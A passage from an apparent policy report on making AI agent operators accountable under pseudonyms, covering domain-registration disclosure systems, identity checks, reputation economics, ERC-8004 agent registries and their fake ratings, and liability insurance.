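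The published records were often wrong. A 2010 study for ICANN by NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, found that fewer than a quarter met all of its accuracy criteria. Owners with something to hide had the strongest reason to give a false name.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, and ICANN adopted temporary rules that let registrars redact owners' personal details. Many registrars did so for customers outside Europe too. Anyone who wanted to learn a hidden name now had to ask the registrar, and each registrar had its own form and standards.

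### ICANN's two-year request service

In November 2023 ICANN opened the Registration Data Request Service, a single website that passes requests to registrars. The registrar still decides each one, and taking part is voluntary. ICANN (2026) reports that users looked up more than 40,400 domains in the two years to 30 November 2025 but submitted only about 3,700 requests. Registrars approved 26% and denied 55%. In the other 19% of cases, they released part of the data or found that it was already public.

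Trademark and copyright owners made 32% of the requests, law enforcement made 16%, and people who chose "other" made 25%. These categories are unreliable because the service does not check who is asking. The *RDRS Standing Committee Findings Report* (2025), from a committee of the GNSO, the ICANN body that makes policy for generic domains, notes that some people wrongly labelled their requests as law enforcement. It also records that registrars downgraded 140 requests marked as urgent and did not upgrade any requests.

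In the committee's figures, which run to June 2025, the median approval took two days and the median denial four. A tenth of approvals took at least 21 days, and a tenth of denials took at least 54. The service had no way to tell domain owners that someone had obtained their details, and it gave them no way to complain.

The system was also expensive for so few requests. By June 2025, ICANN had spent about $2.87 million on it, or roughly $880 for each of the 3,264 requests and $3,430 for each of the 837 full approvals. Most of this was the fixed cost of building and running the system, and each additional request cost ICANN almost nothing.

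Many users never reached the request form. Only a quarter of the 32,690 lookups to June 2025 could lead to a request. Of all lookups, 41% were for domain endings the service did not cover or for invalid domain names, and 24% were for domains whose registrar had not joined. Monthly requests fell from 286 in January 2024 to 68 in June 2025.

Registrars also left the service. *RDRS may not be dead* (Murphy, 2025) reports that Tucows, with about 10 million domains, withdrew in March 2025, complaining that the service gave users a poor experience, harmed privacy and made denial rates look artificially high. Team Internet and Newfold Digital withdrew ten more registrars in June. Participation peaked in February 2025 at 95 registrars with 60% of generic domains, and fell to 80 registrars with 46% by the end of the trial.

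ICANN's board nevertheless decided on 30 October 2025 to keep the service open. According to Dreyfus' *How will ICANN's Registration Data Request Service (RDRS) reshape access* (2026), it will run until December 2027 while ICANN's members debate a permanent system. ICANN (2025) said it would use the time to improve the website and develop a way to authenticate police users. Badii (2025), writing for ICANN's non-commercial users, supported the extension only if the service became more transparent and someone independent oversaw the authentication.

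### Why registrars denied so many requests

A high denial rate could mean that registrars protect their customers well, that requests are poor, or that registrars have too little obligation to help. The committee counted the grounds registrars gave for 1,865 denials up to June 2025, and registrars could choose more than one ground for each denial.

| Ground for denial | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| The law does not allow disclosure | 651 |
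| The request was incomplete, or the requester did not answer questions | 639 |
| Other | 401 |
| The requester had to correct something else first | 287 |
| The request broke the service's terms | 272 |
| The registrar no longer managed the domain | 23 |
| The data was already public | 1 |

Registrars cited the law, the ground most relevant to privacy, in about 35% of denials. If they gave at least one ground for every denial, then in 42% to 64% of denials they cited a fault in the request, meaning that it was incomplete, needed correcting or broke the terms. Some of these were test requests from the service's first months. Faulty requests therefore seem to explain more denials than privacy law does, but registrars chose the grounds themselves, and nobody independent has checked whether they were right.

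Tucows's request system supports the same explanation. Its *Tiered Access update* reports that the company disclosed data in 60% of the 116 requests it received from September to December 2025 and denied only 6%. The company attributes this to better requests, after years of teaching people what to include. The two denial rates are not directly comparable, because Tucows counts a request as abandoned if the requester never answers its questions, while ICANN's service can record it as a denial. Tucows also charges regular commercial users at least $3,000 a year, which probably discourages careless requests. The disclosure rates are easier to compare, and 60% is more than twice 26%.

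Registrars' weak duties made things worse. ICANN's service gave registrars no way to ask requesters questions, so a registrar that used only the website could reject an incomplete request but could not get it fixed. The group that represents business users within ICANN asked that registrars give more detailed and specific reasons for denials, so that its members could improve their requests (BC, 2025). A registrar that disliked the work could also leave the service.

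If someone with no stake in the outcome reviewed a random sample of denied requests, the results would show how many of those requests the registrars should have approved. The committee recommends keeping audits in any permanent system. An agent registry could run such a review from the start at modest cost, and should count unanswered questions separately from denials on the merits.

### Complaints under the 2025 policy

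Registrars have had firmer duties since 21 August 2025, when ICANN's new Registration Data Policy took full effect. The policy applies whether or not they joined the request service. They must publish instructions for requests, consider each properly made request on its merits, and normally answer within 30 days. If they refuse, they must explain why in enough detail for the requester to understand the decision. ICANN's *Disclosure Request Obligations* (2026), a presentation by its compliance staff, lists refusals that fail this standard, such as one that cites "the law" without identifying a specific law.

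Compliance staff enforce the procedure but do not review the decision. A registrar can therefore refuse a strong request as long as it responds on time and gives a proper explanation. This would be a serious gap in a scheme for AI agents, and allowing appeals to an outside adjudicator would close it.

ICANN's *Enforcement of Non-Public Registration Data Disclosure Request Obligations* (2026) counts only 82 complaints from September 2025 to April 2026. Staff rejected 53 as invalid, most often because the complainant did not supply information staff had asked for, and resolved 18 with the registrar. The registrar fixed its published instructions in seven of those 18 cases, and the requester got the data in only three. So few complaints could mean that registrars are complying, or that requesters see little point in a process that cannot overturn a refusal.

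Another 15 of the 82 complaints, counting both rejected and resolved ones, ended because the domain belonged to a proxy service. A proxy service registers a domain in its own name and lets a customer use it. The service's details are public, so the registrar has nothing hidden to disclose, and the policy does not cover the customer's name. With a privacy service, the customer remains the legal owner and only the contact details are replaced, so the registrar must still consider a request for the owner's name. ICANN's board has adopted recommendations for regulating both kinds of service, but they are not yet in force.

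An operator could do the same by paying a company to register an agent in the company's name. An agent registry should require such a company either to disclose its customer under the same rule or to accept full liability for what the agent does.

### Whether hidden names go with more abuse

In 2013 a team led by Richard Clayton of Cambridge University studied privacy and proxy services for ICANN. People who registered domains for harmful purposes used these services more than the owners of comparable lawful sites did. But harmful registrants who did not use them mostly gave contact details that did not work, so banning the services would not have made most harmful registrants reachable. Because the study compared groups at one time, it could not show that privacy services cause abuse.

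Most registrants' names are now hidden, and abuse is common. Aaron, Strutt and Rose, in *Malicious Actors Accounted for as much as 20%*, found that 8.5 million of the nearly 85 million generic domains registered in 2025, or 10%, were on blocklists by mid-May 2026. They expect the true share of malicious domains to be closer to 20%. These figures do not show that redaction increased abuse, because spammers also registered domains in bulk when the directory was public.

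Registrars do little to check the details they hold. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), a study funded by ICANN, tested this by trying to open accounts with false details at the 31 registrars where its researchers had found phishing domains. Every registrar rejected a malformed email address and 26 sent a confirmation email, but only seven noticed that a postal code was too short and only six tested whether the telephone number worked. A victim who wins a disclosure request may therefore receive a false name.

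### Identity checks in Denmark

Denmark's .dk domain is the clearest example of stricter checks. DIFO, the organisation responsible for .dk, began comparing Danish customers' details with state registers in March 2015. This confirmed that a person existed, but a fraudster could still enter someone else's details. From November 2017, Danish customers also had to log in with NemID, the national electronic identity, while foreign customers were assessed for risk and might have to send documents.

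DIFO's *Significantly fewer scam web shops in the .dk zone* reports that a consultant found 3,075 suspected scam shops in November 2017, or 6.73% of active .dk shops. By the end of March 2018 there were 475, or 1.03%. DIFO's *More than 3000 suspected scam web shops closed down* reports that about 50 remained, or 0.12%, after DIFO further tightened the checks on foreigners.

An 85% fall in four months is too large and sudden to dismiss as a coincidence, and the checks could plausibly have caused it, because DIFO closed domains whose owners would not or could not prove who they were. The percentages imply about 46,000 active shops at both of the first two counts, so there is no sign that the checks drove out many honest shops. But the figures come from the organisation that ran the checks, and there was no comparison group. Nobody seems to have counted how many scammers moved to other domain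 endings.

Denmark publishes the names of .dk owners, and *we inform when abuse* (2024), by Punktum dk, the company that runs the domain, mentions this alongside the identity checks when describing the fall in fraud. Publication was not new in 2017, so it can hardly explain the sudden drop by itself. Still, a pseudonymous scheme that keeps verified names confidential might deter people less than one that publishes them.

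Abuse has stayed low. Danish telecoms companies have blocked 3,578 domains under court orders, and Punktum dk reports that only seven of them end in .dk. In 2025, with about 1.3 million domains registered, it contacted 953 owners about suspected abuse and suspended 12 domains after complaints. Nine of the 12 had inaccurate contact information, which is much easier to prove than fraud.

The present rules still let some domains operate before their owners' identities are checked. According to Punktum dk's *Data and ID verification of registrants*, new Danish owners have 30 days to prove their identity before the company suspends the domain. Foreign owners whom its software flags as risky have 25 days to send a photo ID, proof of address and a selfie. Punktum dk plans to cut the deadline to 10 days or fewer for domains under suspicion, but a phishing site can cause harm within hours. An agent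 could do so just as quickly, so a registry should finish its check before the agent can publish anything or spend money.

### China's real-name rule and the move to .ru

In December 2009 China's domain registry, CNNIC, began requiring paperwork from anyone who wanted a domain ending in .cn. Spamhaus (2009), an anti-spam organisation, lists company credentials and a stamped seal among the documents. Buyers also had to submit a photocopy of their ID. At the time, .cn had such a bad reputation for spam and fraud that many foreign networks blocked email with links to .cn sites.

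Spammers quickly moved away from .cn domains. Virus Bulletin's *Spammers move from China to Russia* (2010) reported that by February 2010 there was less spam with .cn links and more with Russian .ru links. Krebs on Security's *Spam Site Registrations Flee China for Russia* (2010) described the same shift and noted that Russia would introduce a similar policy on 1 April. The policy does not seem to have solved Russia's problem. eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules* reported that in August the security company M86 found that a third of the unique domains it saw in spam ended in .ru.

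The timing strongly suggests that China's new conditions drove spammers away, but it does not isolate the effect of the identity check. According to Nosyk and colleagues' summary of *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, by Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, CNNIC had also raised the minimum price of a domain from about $0.15 to $10, and spammers switched to other domain endings. A spammer who needed 1,000 disposable domains would have paid about $150 before the increase and $10,000 after it, which might have deterred them even without the paperwork. The rule also shut out honest people, since private individuals could not register .cn domains again until 2012.

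The improvement also did not last. ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) notes that .dk and .cn both check identities, yet .dk has little abuse while .cn is among the most abused domain endings. The difference may be due to how well each registry checks identities, or to how easy it is to buy a false one.

Driving offenders to other platforms can still count as success for an agent platform, because its own users are then safer. It may achieve almost nothing for a government, or for an insurer with customers on many platforms. When platforms adopt the same checks together, offenders have fewer places to go.

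### Price, automation and restrictions

Nosyk and colleagues tried to separate the factors that make some registrars attractive to criminals. They collected 14,474 domains registered for phishing between August 2023 and January 2024, along with about 15,400 harmless ones. They used one statistical model to study how the number of phishing domains varied across 1,066 combinations of registrar and domain ending, and a second to study what distinguished phishing domains from harmless ones.

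| Feature | Change in the number of phishing domains (first model) | Change in the odds that a domain is for phishing (second model) |
|---|---|---|
| Registration price lower by $1 | About 7% more | No significant difference |
| Discount larger by $1 | 49% more | 1.3% higher |
| Restrictions on who may register | 63% fewer | 19% lower |
| Email or telephone check before purchase | 70% fewer | Not among the significant results reported |
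| Software access for opening accounts or buying domains | 401% more | Not among the significant results reported |

The study's summary gives the 49% figure for each dollar off the registration fee, but the detailed results give it for discounts, and only about 7% for the price itself.

The first model's largest numbers may not show cause and effect. Its 14 factors do not include the registrar's size, and a large registrar will tend to have more phishing domains and more features of every kind. The model also links free security certificates to 81% fewer phishing domains, but a free certificate seems unlikely to deter criminals, so the link probably reflects some other difference between registrars that offer them and those that don't. ICANN itself warns that the 401% figure is a correlation that could change depending on the other factors in the model.

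The second model is more informative because it includes harmless domains. Discounts and restrictions still matter in that model, but their effects are much smaller. ICANN concludes that checks at registration did not appear to deter legitimate customers. Nosyk and colleagues are less confident and suggest that strict rules may put off people who want to register quickly. Neither model can settle this because the study did not observe anyone who gave up on registering.

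The speed of takedowns made almost no difference to where criminals registered domains. Phishing domains stayed up for about an hour on average after appearing on a blocklist, whether or not the researchers reported them, and that can be long enough to steal passwords. If agents are similar, revoking a harmful agent's credential will limit the damage but do little to discourage its operator from registering another. Checks before registration look more promising, especially on accounts that register agents automatically. A study that followed registrars before and after they changed a single rule would provide much better evidence.

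### Europe's 72-hour rule

The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, which member states had to put into national law by October 2024, covers the accuracy of domain records and access to them. Many states missed the deadline, so the duties do not yet apply evenly. Registries and registrars must keep accurate and complete records, including each owner's name, email address and telephone number, and must publish their verification procedures. They must also publish registration details that are not personal data, such as those in many company registrations.

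People with a legitimate reason can request the rest. The registry or registrar must reply within 72 hours to a lawful and properly justified request, although the reply may be a refusal. If ICANN's service had applied that limit to every request, more than half of the denials and at least 30% of the approvals up to June 2025 would have come too late. A strict limit could also lead hurried staff to refuse unclear requests, or to release a name without weighing the risk to the person named.

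An agent registry could set a 72-hour deadline for acknowledging a claim, freezing the bond and telling the operator. It could then give the operator two weeks to object or pay before an adjudicator decides whether the victim still needs the operator's name.

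## Making a pseudonym costly to abandon

Many complaints about agents are too small to justify disclosing the operator's name, and some concern conduct that no bond covers, such as careless work. The operator may still lose business if other people can see the pseudonym's record. But a bad record does not deter an operator who can replace the pseudonym for free.

### Why newcomers pay dues

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies this problem with a repeated game. In each round, players meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Everyone can see what each name did in earlier rounds. After every round, some players leave for good and the same number of new ones arrive.

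If nobody can change names, players can deter cheating by cooperating with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round. Cheating a cooperative partner then raises a player's payoff by 1, but lowers it by 2 in the next round, when the new partner cheats in return.

This rule fails when new names are free, because a cheat can return as a newcomer and be welcomed again. Veterans therefore have to treat newcomers badly enough that nobody wants to become one again. Under what Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", newcomers cooperate with veterans, who sometimes cheat them. If a tenth of the players leave after each round, veterans have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of rounds. Average earnings fall from 1 to about 0.95 per round, so each player loses about half the value of one round of cooperation over their whole time in the game.

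Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than requiring dues from newcomers. Honest newcomers owe them too, because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats. Trusting newcomers until somebody cheats, and only then ceasing to cooperate, would spare them the dues and works if nobody ever makes a mistake. But under that rule, a single malicious player or slip of the keyboard would end all cooperation.

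Real communities also put newcomers at a disadvantage. In eBay's early days, sellers might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear but ship to an established buyer at once. People who traded cards for the game Magic had to send their card first if they lacked a reputation. After an impostor deceived an online group for parents of premature babies, the group started checking that members were such parents, and the suspicion discouraged some newcomers.

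### Entry fees and one name per person

One remedy is to charge a fee for each new name. People can then trust newcomers immediately, because returning under a new name costs money. Unlike a bond, the fee is never refunded, so nobody has to judge misconduct.

It is difficult to set one fee that suits both rich and poor players. In the game above, a player stays for 10 rounds on average and earns about 10. Suppose a given sum matters a hundredth as much to some rich players as it does to poor ones. The fee would have to exceed 111 to stop the rich players from cheating and buying a new name, but no poor player would pay 111 to earn 10.

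Friedman and Resnick prefer to let people commit to a single pseudonym. An intermediary checks who each person is and certifies one pseudonym per person for each "arena", such as a marketplace. It uses a blind signature, which is like signing a document through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The operator creates a key pair, disguises the public key and sends it with a request signed in their real name. The intermediary confirms that it has not already certified this person for that arena, then signs the disguised key. The operator removes the disguise and has a certified key that the intermediary has never seen.

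The intermediary knows that an operator has a pseudonym but not which one, whereas a registry that issues pairwise pseudonyms can link all of an operator's pseudonyms to their name. The intermediary might still guess which pseudonym is the operator's if a new one appears minutes after they apply, so operators should wait a random time before using theirs.

In the game, this restores almost full cooperation without excluding the poor. Players distrust anyone without a certificate and welcome newcomers who have one, because a certified newcomer can't be a returning cheat. But victims can't get an operator's name from a third party, because no third party holds a link between the pseudonym and a name. The rule is also harsh on an operator who loses their key or is banned by mistake, so an agent registry would need an appeals process and a way to replace keys.

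If one certificate covers every agent marketplace, a record of fraud in one follows the operator to the others, but anyone can also link everything the operator's agents did across them. Friedman and Resnick expect a certificate to cover a narrower range of activity where people care more about anonymity.

### What an established name is worth

Suppose an agent with an established pseudonym earns $50 a month more than a new agent that does the same work, and the new agent takes six months to catch up. Abandoning the old pseudonym then costs the operator at most 6 × $50, or $300. If the gap closes steadily over the six months, the cost is about $150. An operator who was about to quit loses nothing by abandoning it.

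The threat of losing a reputation worth at most $300 is too weak to prevent serious fraud. If the chance of being caught is 60%, the operator expects to lose at most $180, which would not deter a $2,000 fraud. The registry could therefore reduce the $3,334 bond calculated earlier by no more than $300 for an operator with a good reputation. Operators can also build a reputation under a second name in advance, so they lose almost nothing by switching unless the registry allows only one name per person.

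*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) provides the best field evidence on the value of a name. One of the researchers, John Swanson, was an experienced eBay dealer with an excellent record. He prepared matched pairs of lots of vintage postcards, and a random draw decided which lot he sold under his own name and which under a new one. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more for lots sold under the established name. At that rate, a good name would add $50 a month to sales of about $617.

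Earlier studies compared different sellers and gave mixed results. One found that golf-club sellers with more than 675 positive comments earned about $46 more per sale than new sellers, over 10% of the average price. Others found no benefit from positive feedback. Resnick and colleagues point out that experienced sellers may also write better listings and answer questions better, which can look like an effect of reputation in such comparisons.

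In a second experiment, buyers would pay new sellers with one or two complaints as much as new sellers with none. The researchers found this surprising, but it fits the theory of cheap pseudonyms. A new seller who gets complaints can start again under a new name, so buyers have little reason to trust a new seller more for having none. Another possible explanation is that buyers didn't notice the complaints.

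### Ratings, stakes and sponsors

Reputation staking puts a pseudonym's standing, or money tied to it, at risk if there is misconduct. The simplest penalty is a lower rating. A platform can make the penalty more severe by linking privileges to the rating, for example by cutting an agent's spending limit from $1,000 to $100 after a proven complaint. But the operator will switch to a new pseudonym as soon as the old one is worth less than a new one.

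A platform can also let people stake money on an agent's rating. If ten supporters each deposit $20 and the agent then provably defrauds someone, the victim can claim the $200. Even if all ten supporters are the operator under different names, the $200 is still at risk. The platform should therefore display the total staked rather than the number of supporters, which is easy to fake.

Vouching gives a sponsor something to lose too. A sponsor may know things about a newcomer that a registry cannot check, and will be careful if a bad choice means a large loss. But a sponsor who puts the same $300 of standing behind 20 newcomers gives each of them little backing, just as a single small bond cannot cover 100 agents. Each promise should therefore reduce the standing the sponsor can pledge to others.

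*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies this principle to payments between agents. Suppose Ana's agent trusts Ben's for up to $10, and Ben's trusts Carl's for up to $10. Ana's agent can pay Carl's agent $5 for a job even though they have never dealt with each other, and the system reserves $5 on both links. If Ana's agent reports a good result, the system releases the reservation and creates a direct $5 link from her agent to Carl's. If her agent reports a bad result, both existing links permanently shrink by $5. Ben loses no money, but his agent can now vouch for less.

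The design limits the damage from a Sybil attack, in which one person uses many false identities to escape penalties or manufacture trust. If honest agents extend a total of $20 of trust to a fraudster's accounts, they can lose at most $20, however many fake accounts the fraudster uses to post praise for one another. A new provider must also pay a non-refundable fee equal to the trust it starts with. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, losses stayed within the limit under attacks with up to 10,000 false identities.

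A patient fraudster can still complete $500 of honest work, gain $500 of trust through good reports, and then cheat those customers out of that amount. A dishonest buyer can also file false complaints, but must first pay honest providers to gain any influence. If a chain is limited to four links, each dollar paid this way lets the buyer destroy up to $3 of trust between honest agents.

Approving a typical payment costs about 4 to 21 cents, which is too much for agents that earn a few cents per job. The trust network is also public, so a pseudonymous operator's links to friends or business partners could reveal the operator's identity.

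### What ERC-8004 records

ERC-8004 is a standard for public agent registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed it in August 2025, and the first registries opened in January 2026. It defines three kinds of record:

- The identity record is a transferable digital token. It points to a file that describes the agent and says how to reach it, and does not require a legal name or a deposit.
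- The reputation record holds ratings. Each is a number with optional labels for what it measures, and may link to evidence such as a payment receipt.
- The validation record is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who repeats the task and loses a deposit for reporting a false result.

An earlier version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard required an agent's permission before a client could rate it. The version in use lets anyone except the agent's owner and authorised operators submit a rating. This stops agents from blocking critical ratings by withholding permission, but it also allows ratings from strangers who have never used the agent.

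The official registries do not include the validation record, the only one of the three designed for checks backed by deposits. Developers withdrew it for rework, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain infrastructure company Alchemy.

The exact number of registered agents is unknown because trackers cover different blockchains and dates. Zhang and colleagues put the figure at more than 550,000 by October 2026. A dashboard run by ASPERN, a company that sells checks on agents, shows 941,317. The live counter in *AI Agents in the Ethereum Ecosystem (ERC-8004)* (Lehmann, 2026) shows 1,172,447 registrations, but only 87,754 (7.5%) have a working description file.

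Many registrations are near-copies of one another. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Of these, 98,702 had a usable description. Those descriptions contained only 14,530 distinct texts, and the 50 most common covered 77% of the described agents. Two agents that share a template may still have different operators, since some platforms register agents for their customers.

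One agent may also have several records. The developer behind *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* has one agent with a separate identity number and score on each of three blockchains, and nothing in the registries links them. An operator with a bad score on one blockchain can therefore start over on another.

### Fake ratings

In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David found that about 95% of the agents registered on Ethereum had no reviewers as of 9 June 2026. The ratings that do exist are often suspect, as the figures from Xiong and colleagues show.

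| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers who appear coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removal of suspect ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

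Xiong and colleagues identified suspect reviewers by tracing who first put money into their accounts. If several reviewers' funds led back to one source, they treated those reviewers as a likely group. This can produce false alarms, because an exchange or platform may fund many strangers' accounts. But there are other signs of automation, such as reviewers who gave long series of agents the same scores and labels. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain also lacked any declared proof of a payment or task.

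Faking a good score is cheap. If an agent has 10 ratings that average 80 out of 100 and customers look for at least 90, ten more ratings of 100 would raise its average to 90 for less than three cents on Base. Typical agents have so few ratings that one perfect score is enough. The standard also doesn't restrict ratings to between 0 and 100, so a single rating can ruin an agent's average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and one new rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

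Genuine ratings wouldn't deter much misconduct at present, because most pseudonyms earn so little. On Base, the median agent whose payments Xiong and colleagues could identify had received $0.70 in total.

Xiong and colleagues recommend combining ratings by median instead of average, limiting each reviewer's influence, and giving more weight to ratings backed by a payment. They would also make reviewers risk a deposit that grows with their influence. Payment receipts offer limited protection because an operator can pay their own agent from a second account and keep the money. Limiting the influence of each funding source would make ratings harder to fake, but a registry that checks operators' identities can more reliably ensure that each person rates an agent only once.

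The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that many practical fixes for reputation systems amount to setting up trusted authorities, which undermines the promise of doing without them. That is a serious objection to calling a reputation registry that relies on them "trustless", but not to using one for accountability, because operators and victims already rely on somebody to hold bonds and judge claims.

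### Shutting out a misuser without a name

A lasting pseudonym lets a service ban an operator, but it also lets the service link everything the operator's agents did there. Some cryptographic credentials allow bans without this linking.

Anonymous blocklisting lets a service exclude whoever wrote an abusive post without learning their identity or what else they posted. In BLAC, a design that Patrick Tsang and colleagues published in 2007, each member has a secret number. Every post carries a ticket computed from that number and a fresh random value, so no two tickets look related. If a post is abusive, the service puts its ticket on a blocklist. Before posting again, each member must prove, without revealing their secret number, that it did not produce any ticket on the list, which the abuser cannot do.

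The proof takes longer as the list grows, which could be a problem for a busy service. An agent also can't build up a good reputation if its posts are unlinkable. Blocklisting is therefore better suited to a forum that wants to keep abusers out than to a marketplace where customers want to see an agent's record.

Rate-limited tokens restrict how much an operator can do. In Privacy Pass, which the IETF standardised in 2024, an issuer checks a user and gives them blindly signed tokens, and a service accepts each token only once. An operator who gets 20 tokens a day can't flood a site with 10,000 comments. But the site can't tell which basic tokens belong to the same operator, so if one posts an abusive comment, it can't refuse that operator's other tokens.

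In a stricter design, anyone who exceeds the limit exposes their own secret key and loses a deposit. The Rate-Limiting Nullifier, a tool from the Ethereum community, uses the same geometry as the threshold schemes described earlier. An operator registers a key and pays a deposit. Each day, their software chooses a new secret line that crosses the vertical axis at the key. It attaches one point on that line to each message, with a proof that the point is genuine.

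Suppose the key is 7, the day's line is y = 7 + 4x and the limit is one message a day. The first message carries the point (2, 15), which reveals nothing about the key. If the operator sends a second message with the point (5, 27), anyone can draw the line through the two points and find the key. They can then use the key to claim the deposit and remove the operator from the group. An operator could claim their own deposit this way, so part of it should go to a victims' fund, as with staged violations.

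Like slashing on Ethereum, this needs no judge, but it works only for rules that a program can check, such as a daily message limit.

### Proof that one person stands behind an account

All these credentials fail if one person can collect 1,000 of them. Ford and Strauss argue that online accountability usually fails because people can throw identities away, not because they are anonymous. They propose "pseudonym parties", events that people attend in person to get one pseudonym each. If all the events happen at the same time, nobody can attend two, and the organisers don't need to know anyone's name. But this would exclude people who are ill, live far away or fear being seen there.

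Identity documents and body scans are easier to use across a whole country, but operators must trust whoever does the checking unless a blind signature prevents the checker from linking them to their pseudonyms. None of these methods stops people from selling or lending their credentials to a straw operator, as the trade in iris-verified accounts shows.

Proof of personhood shows that an account belongs to one person, but not that this person controls the agent or can pay for the harm it does. A company may have good reasons to run 100 agents, so the limit of one per person should apply to operator accounts rather than to agents.

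### Bought names and changed models

An operator who can buy an established name doesn't have to spend six months building one. If such names sell for $40, switching costs the operator in the earlier example $40 instead of $300. ERC-8004 makes sales easy because its identities are transferable tokens, and Singh warns that an agent's reputation transfers with the token. Customers should therefore check when an agent's token was last transferred.

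Banning transfers would not stop owners from selling their pseudonyms. RNWY's *ERC-8004* advertises a non-transferable identity that stays with the user's wallet, which is a sales claim from a company with a competing product. An owner could still sell the key to the whole wallet. The risk that the seller kept a copy of the key would probably lower the price of such names without ending the trade.

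Some transfers are harmless. Xiong and colleagues found that an account associated with the platform Nookplot had received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 to separate addresses, apparently to distribute them to users. Being able to sell a business with its good name can also encourage an owner who plans to retire to keep behaving well until they leave. A registry could allow declared transfers, show the date of each one, and give the new owner a newcomer's spending limits until they build their own record.

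Changing an agent's model creates a similar problem, even if its owner stays the same. As described in the discussion of keys, an operator can swap models without changing the agent's identifier, so a rating from last month may describe software the agent no longer runs. But resetting the whole record after each update would let operators erase complaints by installing a new version.

Keeping separate records for the operator and the agent would be better. The operator's record would show whether they answered complaints, paid claims and obeyed the rules, and it would carry over whenever they changed models. The agent's record would show how well it did its work, and praise from before a major update would count for less. Proven complaints should stay visible in both records, with a note of which version caused them, so that an operator who has fixed a fault can say so without hiding it.

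## Requiring insurance

A reputation worth $300 and a deposit of $3,334 will not cover $50,000 of harm. A platform or registry that expects claims of that size can require each operator to carry liability insurance, which pays the people an operator harms. The insurer needs to know the operator's name, but the platform doesn't.

### A policy number in place of a name

The operator applies to an insurer, proves who they are and describes what their agents can do. The insurer then issues a signed certificate that lists the agent's public key, a policy number, the maximum payout, the harms covered and an expiry date. The platform checks the signature and asks the insurer whether the policy is still in force. If the agent harms someone, the victim sends the policy number and the evidence to the insurer, which contacts the operator and investigates. As with pairwise pseudonyms, the insurer can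 issue a different policy number for each platform.

Motor insurance already works partly this way. After a collision, a British driver can enter the other car's number plate on the askMID website to learn the car's insurer and policy number, but not the driver's name.

Knowing who the insurer is does not always let a victim recover damages in court. In *Cameron v Liverpool Victoria* (2019), a woman knew the registration number and insurer of the car that had hit hers, but the driver had fled and the policy was apparently in a fictitious name. The UK Supreme Court held that she could not sue a driver whom nobody could identify or notify, so she could not get a judgment for the insurer to pay. An agent policy should therefore commit the insurer to answer claims in the operator's place. An independent adjudicator should hear disputes, because an insurer has a financial reason to refuse claims.

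An agent's insurer should also pay the victim even if the operator broke a promise to the insurer, for example by secretly changing models, and then recover the money from the operator. UK law similarly stops a motor insurer from refusing to pay a victim because the insured car was in poor condition.

### Why insurance costs less than a deposit

With a bond or a surety, the operator normally ends up bearing the loss, whereas an insurer normally bears the loss itself and spreads it across its policyholders through premiums.

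Suppose an agent has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a $50,000 claim. The expected loss is $250 a year, and an insurer might charge $400 a year to cover that loss, its expenses and a profit. If the operator's capital costs 8% a year, a $50,000 deposit costs $4,000 a year, or ten times the premium.

| | Who bears a $50,000 loss in the end | Operator's yearly cost before any claim |
|---|---|---|
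| Bond | The operator | $4,000 |
| Surety, at 1% to 3% | The operator, if able to repay | $500 to $1,500 |
| Insurance | All policyholders, through premiums | About $400 |

Insurance is cheaper for operators than a deposit because few of them face a claim in the same year. If 1,000 operators pay $400 each, the insurer collects $400,000 and expects to pay five claims totaling $250,000. If each operator had to deposit $50,000 instead, they would need $50 million in total.

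The insurer needs the operator's name to offer that price. Without the name, an operator with a history of claims could return as a new customer, and the insurer could not recover money after a fraud. Sanctions laws also require insurers to check whom they cover. The insurer's records therefore carry the same risks of leaks and government demands as any other store of names.

The insurer also needs data on past losses. Suppose a claim costs $50,000, and careful operators, who make up half the total, have a 0.5% chance of one, while the careless half have a 2% chance. If the insurer cannot tell them apart, the average expected loss is $625, so careful operators would pay at least two and a half times their own expected loss of $250. If that price drives them out, which economists call adverse selection, the average rises to $1,000. Compulsory insurance prevents this by keeping careful operators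 in the pool, but they then subsidise the careless ones.

Little data on agents exists so far. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, shows how widely the cost of false AI output can vary. An Air Canada chatbot's mistake cost the airline C$812, while a plaintiff is claiming $110 million from Google for defamation by its AI search summaries. Insurers respond to such uncertainty by capping payouts, so victims bear any loss above the cap.

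### Careless and malicious operators

Insurance can make operators less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. In the earlier example, a $300 check cuts the chance of a $50,000 loss from 2% to 1%. An operator with full cover at a fixed premium gains nothing by paying for the check. If the operator must pay the first $5,000 of any claim, called the deductible, the check saves them only $50 on average. The deductible, like the bond in that example, would have to exceed $30,000 to make the check worth buying, and many operators could not pay that much.

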